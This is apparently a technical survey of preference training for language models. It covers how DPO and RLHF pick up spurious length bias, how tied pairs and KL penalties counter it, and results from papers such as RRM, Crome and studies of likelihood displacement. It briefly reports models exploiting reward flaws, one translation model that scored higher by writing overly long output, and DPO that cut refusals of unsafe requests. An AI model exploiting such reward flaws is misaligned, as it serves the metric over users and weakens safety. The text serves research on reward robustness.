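Suppose judges' choices follow a Bradley–Terry model that uses only the causal features, so that the first response wins with probability σ(βw·Δφ_c) for some weights w. The expected logistic loss is smallest when the trained model's probabilities equal the true ones, which happens when θ̃_c = w and θ̃_s = 0. If no combination of features is redundant, the loss is strictly convex, so this is the only minimum. The result holds for large margins and for any correlation short of a perfect one. The trained model may still use length, but only as much as the reference model did.

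The linearized formula agrees. Setting θ̃_s = 0 in its two equations gives θ̃_c = (2/β)Σ_cc⁻¹μ_c from the causal equation, and substituting this into the spurious one gives

μ_s = Σ_sc Σ_cc⁻¹ μ_c.

Mean bias and leakage cancel exactly under this condition. In the first example, the condition requires a mean length difference of 0.05. The two terms are then +0.133 and −0.133, and the weights are 0.20 for content and 0 for length.

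Labels based on content alone produce this value of μ_s. Let D be the feature difference between two responses in random order, and let y be +1 if the first wins and −1 if it loses. Then μ = E[yD]. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average of y for a given D is tanh(βw·D_c/2), or about βw·D_c/2 when margins are small. The small-margin approximation gives μ_c = (β/2)Σ_cc w and μ_s = (β/2)Σ_sc w, which satisfy the condition.

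The labels do not have to follow a Bradley–Terry model in the common case where the average length difference is a linear function of the content difference, as it is for Gaussian features. Any labelling rule that uses only content then gives μ_s = Σ_sc Σ_cc⁻¹ μ_c, even a rule that always picks the better response. The exact loss leads to the same conclusion, because the part of length that content cannot predict is noise with respect to these labels, and adding zero-mean noise to a margin raises the average of a convex loss. With error-free labels, the content weight would grow without limit, but a nonzero length weight would still never help.

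Moya and colleagues define "generically" as holding for all problem instances except a set of measure zero, and they acknowledge in their proof that exact cancellation is possible. The theorem is therefore correct if μ and Σ can take any values independently. But in preference data, μ depends on how judges label the pairs. If the judges attend only to quality, their labels can place μ exactly in the exceptional set. Good labelling may therefore normally produce a case that randomly chosen values would almost never produce.

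Thornley and colleagues' version omits the word, and it is false when the features are Gaussian and the labels follow quality without error. The paper's closest thing to a reply is its remark that the theory does not require Bradley–Terry judges and depends only on the statistics of the feature differences. That is true of the formula, but it does not explain why those statistics should avoid the cancellation.

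The paper compares three kinds of simulated data, each with 10,000 pairs and β = 0.5. In the first, called no_BT, Moya and colleagues drew the feature differences Δφ of the strict pairs from a Gaussian distribution with nonzero mean μ and covariance matrix C. Margins stayed below 1, and the spurious weights approached the predicted values. But for such data, Bayes' rule gives odds of exp(2μᵀC⁻¹Δφ) in favour of a pair's given label over the reverse. If these odds give the spurious feature a nonzero weight, the simulated judge favours that feature even between responses with equal causal features, which contradicts the paper's assumption that preferences are invariant to spurious features.

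In the BT_full data, the judge gives some weight to spurious features. Only the BT_causal data combine correlated features with a judge who uses causal features alone. In the run on those data, the norm of the spurious weights overshot the predictions, then drifted down but was still above them after 15,000 steps. Moya and colleagues attribute this to margins above 1, where the linear theory is inaccurate.

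Incomplete training and sampling error could also explain the nonzero final norm, even if the true optimum is zero. With a step size of 0.005 and small margins, these steps multiply the error along a direction by exp(−4.7λ), where λ is the mean square of the feature differences in that direction. If λ = 0.25, as for the difference between two unit-variance features with a correlation of 0.75, about 31% of the error remains. With 10,000 pairs, sampling error alone would give five spurious weights a norm of about 0.09, even if the spurious features were uncorrelated with the causal ones.

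Another simulation seems to support the claim, but a limit on the model's weights could also explain its result. Labels depended only on causal features, and spurious features had a correlation of 0.75 that reversed at test time. Accuracy on the reversed data stayed just below one half with up to 50,000 training pairs. The simulation also limited the norm of the weight vector to 1. If the norm of the judge's true weights exceeds 1, the model cannot reach them, and spreading weight over correlated features is an efficient way to raise the margins. In that case, the limit rather than the labels could preserve spurious weight at any amount of data.

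The claim can still be true when the labels do not fit a linear Bradley–Terry model. Suppose two kinds of pair are equally common. In one, the better response has one more unit of content and is one unit longer. In the other, it has three more units of content and the same length. The table shows the infinite-data weights at β = 1 for two judges who ignore length.

| How the judge chooses | Exact content weight | Exact length weight | Linearized content weight | Linearized length weight |
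|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with a content weight of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Picks the better response 80% of the time in every pair | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The second judge is equally reliable on both kinds of pair, so the correct log odds are log 4 = 1.39 for each. A reward linear in content alone would give three times the margin to pairs with three times the content difference, so the model uses length to make up the deficit in the close pairs. No amount of data removes this spurious weight, even though the judge ignores length. For the Bradley–Terry judge, the linearized formula gives a small length weight that is absent from the exact optimum.

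Real judges may respond to length itself, and their reliability probably does not follow a linear model exactly, so spurious weight could plausibly persist in practice. It would come from a mismatch between the labels and the model, and the correlation between length and quality is not enough to produce it.

### What ties do when the labels are correct

Ties can still be useful when the optimum has no spurious weight, because real training uses limited data and often stops early. If the mean length difference in the first example is 0.05, the correct weights are 0.20 and 0. With 1,000 strict pairs, the fitted length weight varies around zero from sample to sample. Adding 250 ties with a mean squared length difference of 4 reduces this variation.

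| Training data | Standard deviation of the length weight |
|---|---|
| 1,000 strict pairs | 0.073 |
| With 250 ties, each with one random label | 0.048 |
| With 250 balanced ties | 0.031 |

Random labels are less effective because their effects do not cancel exactly (see the previous section). Entering each tie twice, once with each response preferred, should therefore give a more precise result for the same set of ties.

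Early stopping matters because training starts in the direction of μ rather than Σ⁻¹μ. In the same example, the length weight initially grows half as fast as the content weight. If training follows the gradient of the linearized loss in small steps, the length weight rises to 0.038 before falling back to zero. A model stopped near this peak would favour longer responses even with perfect labels and infinite data. With 20% balanced ties, the peak drops to 0.026. The rise and fall resemble the path of the spurious weights in the BT_causal run.

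When the labels do not follow the model, adding ties reduces a bias that adding strict pairs would preserve. For the judge who is right 80% of the time, 20% ties with a mean squared length difference of 4 lower the linearized length weight from 0.80 to 0.25. But the margin in the close pairs also falls from 1.20 to 0.70, further below the correct 1.39, because the model can no longer use length to compensate.

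### Where the quadratic form fails

A log-linear policy has the fixed features that the theory assumes, but its margins may still move outside the range where the local approximation holds. The logistic loss then has less curvature than the formula assumes, so the same push moves the weights further.

**The curvature correction.** Moya and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the predicted weights by (1/4)/ζ, where

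ζ = E[σ(m)(1 − σ(m))]

is the average curvature at the trained model's margins. If all margins are close to zero, ζ is ¼ and the correction has no effect. For normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1, ζ is 0.207 and the weights are 1.21 times the uncorrected prediction. With a standard deviation of 3, ζ is 0.115 and the factor is 2.18. In the BT_full run, where margins were well above 1, the corrected formula matched the spurious weights and the uncorrected one underestimated them.

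The correction is exact if the feature differences D, taken in random order, follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. By Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian variables, the average gradient of the strict pairs' penalties is then β²ζΣθ̃. Setting this equal to the push (β/2)μ gives the corrected formula, θ̃ = Σ⁻¹μ/(2βζ). For other distributions, a single factor may not be enough, because large margins can reduce the curvature more in some directions than in others. Calculating ζ also requires the trained weights, so the formula is more useful for explaining the outcome of training than for predicting it.

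Ties need a further correction because their margins usually differ from those of strict pairs. If their feature differences are also Gaussian, the same derivation gives

θ̃ = (1/(2βζ)) · [Σ + ((1 − α)/α)(ζ_tie/ζ)Σ_tie]⁻¹ μ,

where ζ is the average curvature of the strict pairs and ζ_tie that of the ties. As training raises the margins of strict pairs, ζ falls. But if the spurious weights remain small, the margins of the ties stay near zero and ζ_tie stays near ¼. With a standard deviation of 3 for the strict margins, each tie then counts about 2.2 times as much relative to a strict pair as the quadratic formula predicts. Conversely, ties with very large spurious differences can have large margins themselves, which makes them weaker than predicted. A developer who replaced ties with a fixed ridge penalty would lose both effects.

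In real data, tied responses rarely have exactly equal causal features, so most ties are near-ties. If their causal differences have a mean square of τ² and the labels are still balanced, near-ties also penalize the causal weights. In the quadratic approximation, they add (1 − α)τ²/α to the causal part of Σ and (1 − α)σ²/α to the spurious part. The table uses the first example again, with 20% near-ties and σ² = 4.

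| Mean squared causal difference τ² | Content weight | Length weight | Length weight ÷ content weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.183 | 0.034 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.178 | 0.036 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.142 | 0.044 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.085 | 0.059 | 0.69 |

Small causal differences between the tied responses have little effect on the result. In a simulation with τ² = 0.1 and σ² = 5, Moya and colleagues found that near-ties sharply reduced the spurious weights and still moved the causal weights towards their target. But when the responses differ as much in content as in length, the near-ties act as a uniform ridge penalty. Both weights are then smaller than without ties, but the length weight is larger relative to the content weight. A developer who measured only the length weight would mistake this for an improvement.

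Judges could instead decide which response in each near-tie is slightly better. This would keep the push towards content, which balanced labels discard. Thornley and colleagues reply that spurious features are most likely to sway judges in such close decisions. If judges lean even slightly towards the longer response, the near-ties push the model towards length, and the spurious weight may grow. They also point out that the benefit of a correct label disappears as the two responses approach equal quality. The choice therefore depends on how much the responses differ in quality and how reliable the judges are. Balanced labels are safer for the closest pairs, and the case for judging becomes stronger as τ² increases.

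## How added pairs combine with the KL penalty

RLHF keeps a model near its reference model by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward, and DPO builds the same penalty into its loss through β. Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular way to restrain RLHF as of 2026. Adding pairs labeled as ties also keeps the model near the reference model, so a developer needs to know when ties duplicate the KL penalty and when they have an effect that a larger β cannot produce.

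### The KL divergence close to the reference model

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) derives an exact formula for the KL divergence between two log-linear policies. If the trained model's weights differ from the reference model's by θ̃, the formula gives

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = log E[exp(θ̃·φ)] − E[θ̃·φ],

where both averages are over the reference model's responses. For small θ̃, the right-hand side is half the variance of θ̃·φ, so

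KL ≈ ½ θ̃ᵀFθ̃,

where F is the covariance matrix of the features among the reference model's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. RLHF uses the divergence in the other direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which has the same second-order form. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* identifies F as the Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitively a model's probabilities respond to its weights.

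Near the reference model, the KL penalty is therefore a ridge penalty of the form λbᵀQb, with Q = F. It penalizes changes most strongly along directions in which the reference model's responses vary most. If the responses vary widely in length but hardly at all in politeness, it penalizes a change in the length weight more than an equal change in the politeness weight.

A similar approximation holds without fixed features. Let g(y) be the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability of y to the reference model's. When the two models are close, the KL divergence between them is about half the variance of g over the reference model's responses. *VERPO* (2026) derives the corresponding formula for a small shift in the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens.

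### Ties between samples from the reference model

Suppose a developer draws two independent responses to a prompt from the reference model and adds them as a balanced tie, whatever their quality. The tie's margin is m = β[g(y) − g(y′)]. The difference between two independent draws has mean zero and twice the variance of a single draw, so for small margins the average penalty, leaving out the constant log 2, is

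E[m²]/8 = (β²/8) · 2 Var(g) ≈ (β²/2) · KL.

Such ties are therefore equivalent to the KL penalty to second order for any model, including a lookup table. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) goes from pairs to a covariance in the same way for reward gradients, but drops the factor of 2 in its last line. The factor matters here because the number of ties needed to match a given penalty depends on it. Matching the effect of adding c · KL to the average loss on strict pairs requires 2c/β² ties per strict pair. With c = 0.25, this is half a tie per strict pair at β = 1 and 50 at β = 0.1.

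The two penalties no longer match at larger margins. Suppose the reference model has only two possible responses, both equally likely, and β = 1. A balanced tie between them contributes exactly KL(π_ref ‖ π) + log 2 to the loss. The table compares this KL term with the divergence that RLHF uses and with the quadratic approximation.

| Margin | RLHF penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref) | Tie penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π) | m²/8 |
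|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.328 | 0.434 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.603 | 1.325 | 2.000 |

The RLHF penalty is at most log 2 (about 0.69), which it reaches when the model always gives the same response. The tie penalty keeps growing as the model approaches that point, because it also counts the response that the model has almost stopped giving.

Ties between random samples also hold back learning about content, because the samples differ in content as well as length. A developer can make ties that differ only in length by fixing a response's content and drawing two lengths from the reference model's distribution for that content. The KL divergence splits exactly into a part from changes in content and a part from changes in length at a given content. To second order, these ties add a KL penalty of β²/2 times the length part and no penalty on the content part.

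The developer can also choose larger length differences than the reference model would produce. Doubling every difference quadruples the penalty on the length weight in the quadratic approximation, and still adds nothing to the penalty on content.

### Raising β compared with adding ties

In Moya and colleagues' formula for the DPO loss in a log-linear policy, −log σ(βθ̃·Δφ), β appears only in the product βθ̃, where θ̃ is the change in weights. The same holds for the loss on balanced ties. Doubling β therefore exactly halves the weight changes that minimize the loss, whatever the size of the margins. A larger β shrinks the changes to causal and spurious weights in the same proportion.

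The table uses the previous section's example, which has one content feature and one length feature. The explicit KL penalty added to the DPO loss is c · ½θ̃ᵀFθ̃, with c = 0.25.

| Training | Content weight | Length weight | Length ÷ content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pairs, β = 1 | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.50 |
| Strict pairs, β = 2 | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 with explicit KL, F = identity matrix | 0.085 | 0.059 | 0.69 |
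| β = 1 with explicit KL, F = Σ/2 | 0.107 | 0.053 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 with 20% length ties | 0.183 | 0.034 | 0.19 |
| β = 2 with 20% length ties | 0.091 | 0.017 | 0.19 |

Only the ties reduce the model's reliance on length relative to content. A developer can use the ties to set the ratio of the length and content weights, and then use β to set the overall size of both weights.

The explicit KL penalty makes the ratio worse when F is the identity matrix, that is, when content and length are uncorrelated among the reference model's responses and each has variance 1. Strict pairs alone give a fairly small length weight because content accounts for part of the length advantage of preferred responses. Penalizing both weights equally weakens this adjustment. As c grows, the ratio approaches 0.8, the ratio of the two mean differences.

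If the strict pairs are independent samples from the reference model, F is exactly Σ/2, because labelling a pair can reverse the sign of Δφ but cannot change ΔφΔφᵀ. The curvature of the KL penalty is then proportional to that of the strict pairs, and the penalty only scales the weights down. So unlike the effect of β, the effect of an explicit KL penalty on the ratio depends on where the training pairs came from.

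The result for β applies to the minimum of the loss, which a run that stops early may not reach. A larger β also increases the gradients at the start of training, so with plain gradient descent it can initially move the weights further from the reference model.

### Bias already in the reference model

In DPO, a tie has zero margin when the trained model keeps the reference model's odds. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimal log odds for any pair as the reference model's log odds plus (r₁ − r₂)/β. This is the earlier formula for near-ties, written in terms of rewards. For two equally good responses, the added term is zero. If the reference model gives the longer one four times the probability of the shorter, the trained model does too, whatever the value of β.

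Strict pairs can override the reference model if β is small enough. Suppose the shorter response has a reward 0.5 higher than the longer one. At β = 1, the odds in favour of the longer response fall from 4 to 2.4, so the longer response is still more likely. At β = 0.1, they fall to 0.03.

In a log-linear policy, the final length weight is the reference model's length weight plus θ̃_s. If the reference model starts with a length weight of 0.30, the final weight is 0.380 without ties and 0.334 with 20% ties. Adding more ties cannot bring it below 0.30. A ridge penalty on θ̃ would have the same limitation, but a penalty on the full weight θ_s could remove the bias.

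A developer who knows the reference model's odds can correct for them with a soft label. To make the two responses equally likely, the label must give the longer response a win probability of

q = σ(−β log[π_ref(longer|x)/π_ref(shorter|x)]).

With odds of 4, this is 0.20 at β = 1 and 0.465 at β = 0.1. But equal odds may be the wrong target, because each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. A particular long answer is therefore often less likely than a particular short one, even in a model that tends to write long answers.

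Yang and colleagues also claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the optimal policy gives every preferred response a higher probability than its rival, but their formula doesn't support this. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy is flexible enough, the expected DPO loss and the RLHF objective have their optimum at the same odds between the two responses, whichever is more probable. The condition only affects whether the developer is satisfied with that optimum. The two methods can still diverge for other reasons. For example, if every label is free of error, DPO keeps raising the margins, while RLHF with a fixed reward reaches an optimum with finite margins.

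The practical concern is sound because preference training often starts from a model that needs correction. Yang and colleagues respond by adding constraints that favour the preferred response in absolute terms, not only relative to the reference model. In *IRPO*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that DPO's pull toward the reference model can produce poor results when that model is not optimal. Neither method specifies what odds two equally good responses should have.

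### Ties in a separate reward model

In RLHF, a developer can add the ties when training the reward model and apply the KL penalty afterwards. Suppose the reward is w·φ, with the same features as the policy. Minimizing the logistic loss on strict pairs and ties gives weights w*. The policy that exactly solves the RLHF objective multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(w*·φ/β), so its weights change by w*/β. DPO minimizes the same loss with βθ̃ in place of w, so it also gives θ̃ = w*/β. The two methods therefore give the same policy, provided the minimum is unique and the second stage of RLHF reaches its optimum. With 20% ties and β = 2, both give the weights in the last row of the table above, 0.091 and 0.017.

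The results can differ if the policy cannot represent the reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies this case by approximating the expected reward to first order and the KL penalty to second order. Near the reference model, RLHF then maximizes

θ̃·Cov(φ, r) − (β/2) θ̃ᵀFθ̃,

with the solution θ̃ = (1/β) F⁻¹Cov(φ, r). This is a linear regression of the reward on the policy's features, using the reference model's responses as data. DPO instead fits the policy to the preference pairs. The paper shows that the approximations are accurate when β is large enough to keep both methods close to the reference model.

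As an extreme example, suppose the reward model scores both content and length, but the policy's only feature is length. Among the reference model's responses, each extra unit of length comes with an average of 0.5 extra units of content. The other numbers are the same as in the running example at β = 1.

| Ties in the training data | Policy's length weight, DPO | Policy's length weight, RLHF |
|---|---|---|
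| None | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 20% | 0.080 | 0.126 |
| Share approaching 100% | 0 | 0.100 |

With enough ties, the reward model gives no weight to length and a weight of 0.20 to content. The RLHF policy still learns to write longer responses, because they have more content on average and the policy can change only length. In DPO, the ties prevent this by penalizing the policy's own length weight. A large language model can change much more than length, but length may be easier to change than accuracy, so its responses may still get longer even if the reward does not depend on length.

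Recent work on the limits of the KL penalty strengthens the case for correcting the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a policy can follow a faulty reward but does not repair the reward. The paper also cites two successful 2025 projects that trained models to reason without a KL penalty. One used rewards from fixed rules, and the other removed the penalty because it restrained useful changes.

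*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tested the KL penalty with two kinds of reward model. Policies trained on an ordinary reward model, which can overestimate the quality of unfamiliar responses, performed much better with the penalty than without it. Policies trained on a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic, so that it would avoid such overestimates, performed better without the penalty.

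Ties can likewise make a reward model less dependent on the KL penalty, but only along the directions they cover. In the running example, a response with one more unit of content has the higher reward unless the other response is at least 2 units longer. With 20% ties, the other response has to be more than 5 units longer. This comparison does not involve β, so it holds even if the developer drops the KL penalty. If the reward has a second flaw that the ties do not address, optimizing without the penalty can still exploit it.

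### Both probabilities can fall

A tie constrains only the difference between two log probability ratios. Suppose the reference model gives two tied responses probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10 and all other responses a total of 0.70. If training changes these to 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97, the odds between the tied responses are still 2 to 1, so the tie's margin is zero and the tie does not oppose the change. A KL penalty does oppose it, because the KL divergence rises to 0.25, assuming the odds among the other responses stay the same.

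Ties between many samples from the reference model would counteract a shift in probability between one group of responses and the rest, because some of the ties would pair a response in the group with one outside it. If ties link every possible response to every other, directly or through a chain, the only policy with zero margin on all of them is the reference model. Ties that a developer writes for one attribute usually link responses only into small separate groups, and they don't constrain the total probability of each group.

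In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this freedom in strict pairs. They call it *likelihood displacement* when preference training lowers its loss but also lowers the average log probability of the preferred responses. In their simplest experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

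| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mostly forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

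The change is harmless when probability moves to another form of the same answer, but not in the first row, where training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely. In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over other responses. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

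According to their theory, displacement comes mainly from pairs whose responses have similar hidden embeddings, the internal vectors from which the model computes its next token. The derivation simplifies the network by treating these vectors as freely trainable. Still, a similarity score based on the theory identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the fall in refusals, and did so more effectively than adding a term that directly rewards the preferred response's probability.

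This matters for ties because two responses that tie and differ in only one attribute are very similar. A balanced tie does not start displacement, since it has no gradient at a margin of zero. A tie with one label has a gradient there, and under Razin and colleagues' theory it is the kind of pair most likely to lower the probabilities of both responses. Using both labels therefore removes a possible source of displacement as well as the random push. It does not address displacement from the strict pairs, which calls for a KL penalty over the model's own responses or a better selection of pairs.

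### Translation and summarization with ties

Chen and colleagues, whose losses for ties are described in an earlier section, measured how ties affect a model's distance from the reference model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for Chinese–English and French–English translation and a 2.8-billion-parameter model for summarization. For translation, they sampled 32 candidates per source sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric. They treated the best and worst candidates as a clear pair and the two different candidates with the closest scores as a tie. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese and 800 for French.

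The summarization data had no marked ties, so Chen and colleagues trained a DPO model on all the data and treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie. About 15% of the pairs counted as ties. The researchers then trained models with and without ties at many values of β.

Ties usually kept plain DPO closer to the reference model, with lower KL divergence in 19 of 22 comparisons at the same β. In Chinese–English translation at β = 0.5, the divergence fell from 51.0 to 15.5. It rose by 1.8 to 5.3 in the other three comparisons, two in French–English translation and one in summarization. Chen and colleagues used a single random seed and estimated each divergence from 256 samples, so these increases may be noise.

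The next table gives the best BLEURT score for each method on Chinese–English translation and the lowest KL divergence at which the method reached it. It omits one DPO model that scored 67.7 by writing translations about three times too long. The starting model scored 61.6.

| Method | Best BLEURT | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 |
| DPO with ties | 66.6 | 18.2 |
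| Rao–Kupper loss with ties | 67.1 | 11.7 |
| Davidson loss with ties | 67.1 | 13.3 |

Adding ties slightly lowered the best score of plain DPO. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson losses, which treat a tie as a separate outcome, matched DPO's best score while keeping the model much closer to the reference model. In summarization at β = 0.3, a reward model compared outputs with human-written summaries. DPO had a win rate of 63.7% at a KL divergence of 10.0 when trained on clear pairs, and 58.6% at 4.5 when ties were added. Rao–Kupper reached 68.0% at 12.5, and Davidson 68.8% at 22.5. On this task, the tie-aware losses moved the model further from the reference than DPO did at the same β. Their advantage appears when models are compared at similar divergences.

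**Ties with one label.** The plain DPO runs do not test balanced ties, because each translation tie had a single label and each summarization tie kept its original label. All the ties therefore had a push as well as a penalty. To check whether the labels mattered, Chen and colleagues reversed them all in the summarization data. The win rate was 60.9% with the reversed labels and 58.6% with the original labels. With 256 comparisons per model, this difference could easily be chance, so the labels probably contained little information about quality.

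Margins on new translations suggest that the push had a separate effect. The table gives results for held-out pairs at β = 0.1.

| Method | Mean margin, clear pairs | Standard deviation, tied pairs | Standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| DPO with ties | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Rao–Kupper loss with ties | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Davidson loss with ties | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

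All four methods had average margins near zero on tied pairs. For DPO trained on clear pairs, this was only because large positive and negative margins cancelled, whereas the tie-aware losses kept individual margins fairly small. Plain DPO with single labels reduced the margins on clear and tied pairs by similar factors, much as a uniform penalty would. The tie-aware losses, which have no push on ties, reduced margins selectively. Balanced ties have no push either, so they might behave more like the Davidson loss, but this experiment cannot confirm that. The tie-aware losses also change the loss on clear pairs, which could explain part of their advantage. Many margins on clear pairs are also well above 1, where the quadratic formulas are not accurate.

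The way Chen and colleagues built the translation ties helps explain the large fall in KL divergence. Both candidates in each tie came from the reference model, and they could differ in wording, length or anything else that left the score nearly unchanged. The ties were not designed to target one spurious feature, so by the argument above they should act much like a general KL penalty, with less effect on the direction that BLEURT measures.

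A low KL divergence did not guarantee normal length. In French–English translation at β = 1.2, a model trained with DPO on clear pairs and one trained using the Rao–Kupper loss with ties both ended at a divergence of 11.8 from the reference model. The DPO model's translations were 0.98 times as long as the human ones, while the Rao–Kupper model's were 1.57 times as long. The DPO model scored 38.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, and the Rao–Kupper model scored 24.4. Their BLEURT scores were nearly identical, at 76.5 and 76.3. Two models can therefore have the same divergence from the reference model but differ from it in very different ways, and ties that do not vary length systematically may do little to constrain length.

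The final version of Chen and colleagues' paper, published at NeurIPS 2025, adds experiments with other kinds of tie. In a further translation test, they treated two responses as tied when different quality measures disagreed about which was better. For school mathematics problems, they sampled eight solutions from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and, if all eight were correct, treated two random ones as a tie. The tie-aware losses improved on DPO in both settings. Chen and colleagues attribute the mathematics gain to the model keeping more of the answers it already had right.

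## How pairs are built and which directions they penalize

A balanced tie makes a model less sensitive to whatever differs between the pair's two responses, and affects nothing else. To penalize length, a developer needs pairs that differ in length but match in quality. Real pairs usually differ in other ways too. A balanced tie only penalizes sensitivity to these unintended differences, while a strict pair also pushes the model to favor whichever of these features the winning response has.

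### Swapping the prompts

An answer about tax law doesn't help someone who asked for a bread recipe, however long or well formatted it is. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) builds pairs on this principle. It shuffles a preference dataset twice, so that each prompt comes with its own two responses and four responses to other prompts. These six responses form 15 pairs, one of which is the original comparison. Eight pairs match one of the prompt's own responses with a response to another prompt, and the prompt's own response always wins, even if it lost the original comparison. The other six pairs contain only responses to other prompts, and *RRM* labels them as ties, which it calls neutrals.

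A log-linear model can have a relevance feature, which depends on both the prompt and the response, and features such as length and formatting, which depend only on the response. The two responses in a neutral pair are equally irrelevant to the prompt, so the pair penalizes only the response-only features. The developer does not need to know which of these features the model misuses.

The eight strict pairs push the model towards relevance. They exert no net push on length, because each response wins four pairs under its own prompt and loses four under other prompts. But they add curvature to the loss along length differences, so while margins are small, they affect length much as the neutral pairs do.

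Liu and colleagues then filter the added pairs. They train a reward model on the original data, run it on a random half of the added pairs and keep those where its predicted probability is off by at least 0.2. This means they keep a neutral pair if the model gives one response a probability of at least 70%, and a strict pair if it gives the correct response at most 80%. A model that favours length will mostly fail on strict pairs whose relevant response is short, so the winners in the strict pairs they keep tend to be shorter than the losers. The filter therefore adds a push against the model's existing biases. Consistent with this, about 60% of the original winners were longer than the losers, but after augmentation the winners were shorter on average.

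The added pairs raised a 9-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on difficult chat questions rose by 14 points, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues also used each reward model to label data for DPO. Using the augmented reward model made the language model's answers 29% shorter and raised its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 33.5% to 52.5%. Leaving out the neutrals gave a win rate of 51.7% and the same average length, so the strict pairs and the filter seem to account for most of the improvement.

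Neutrals penalize the wrong thing when a response's quality does not depend on the prompt. A valid proof and a flawed one are equally irrelevant to a request for a recipe, but a neutral made from them trains the model to ignore the flaw. This may have contributed to the fall in reasoning accuracy, although Liu and colleagues suggest instead that mathematics and code contain fewer misleading surface features. The rule for strict pairs fails when a response written for another prompt also suits the current one. For example, a refusal written for one dangerous request is also a good reply to another, but the rule ranks it below a harmful answer to the second request.

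Liu and colleagues claim that training on the combined data removes any effect of surface features on the predicted preference. This claim is too strong, because the training set still contains the original pairs, in which length predicts the winner.

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) had already tried pairing a prompt's own response with a random one, and found in preliminary experiments that this weakened the link between reward and length. It also balanced the original data so that winners were longer as often as shorter, but on one dataset the reward still depended strongly on length. Balancing removes the mean spurious bias described earlier, but correlation leakage can still give length a weight.

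### Editing one attribute at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that creates strict pairs by rewriting answers. A language model lists the attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrites the answer to improve or degrade one of them. Crome labels the better version as preferred.

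A rewrite rarely changes only one attribute of an answer. Adding a relevant fact usually makes the answer longer, so the pair pushes the model towards length as well as relevant facts. Crome counters this by showing the same two answers under an unrelated question and labelling them as a tie. Suppose the better answer has one more unit of relevant facts and one more unit of length. The margin on the original pair is the sum of the weights on relevant facts and length, so this pair alone cannot determine each weight. Under the unrelated question, the facts are irrelevant, so the margin is just the length weight. For any given margin on the original pair, the total loss is therefore lowest when the length weight is zero.

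Crome's loss for a tie equals that of a balanced tie with total weight one. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would reward large margins, but the paper's description makes the intention clear.) The table shows RewardBench accuracy for two kinds of reward model based on Gemma-2-9B. A pairwise model reads both responses together, and a Bradley–Terry model scores each separately.

| Training data | Pairwise model | Bradley–Terry model |
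|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 81.2% | 79.1% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 83.5% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 85.5% |

The largest gains over RRM were on safety questions, where the pairwise model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 87.1%.

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Srivastava and colleagues found that ties helped considerably. One likely reason is that RRM's strict pairs are already balanced on every feature that does not depend on the prompt. Crome's are not, because improving an answer tends to change its length and style in a consistent direction, so Crome needs the ties to offset the imbalance.

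Srivastava and colleagues also tested two ways to make ties without changing the question. One paraphrases an answer, and the other rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content. With either method, if the rewrite changes the answer's quality, the tie penalizes the model for scoring that difference. Both methods still did better than strict pairs alone. Ties under unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, while content-matched ties did best on reWordBench, which tests whether reward models keep their rankings when inputs are reworded.

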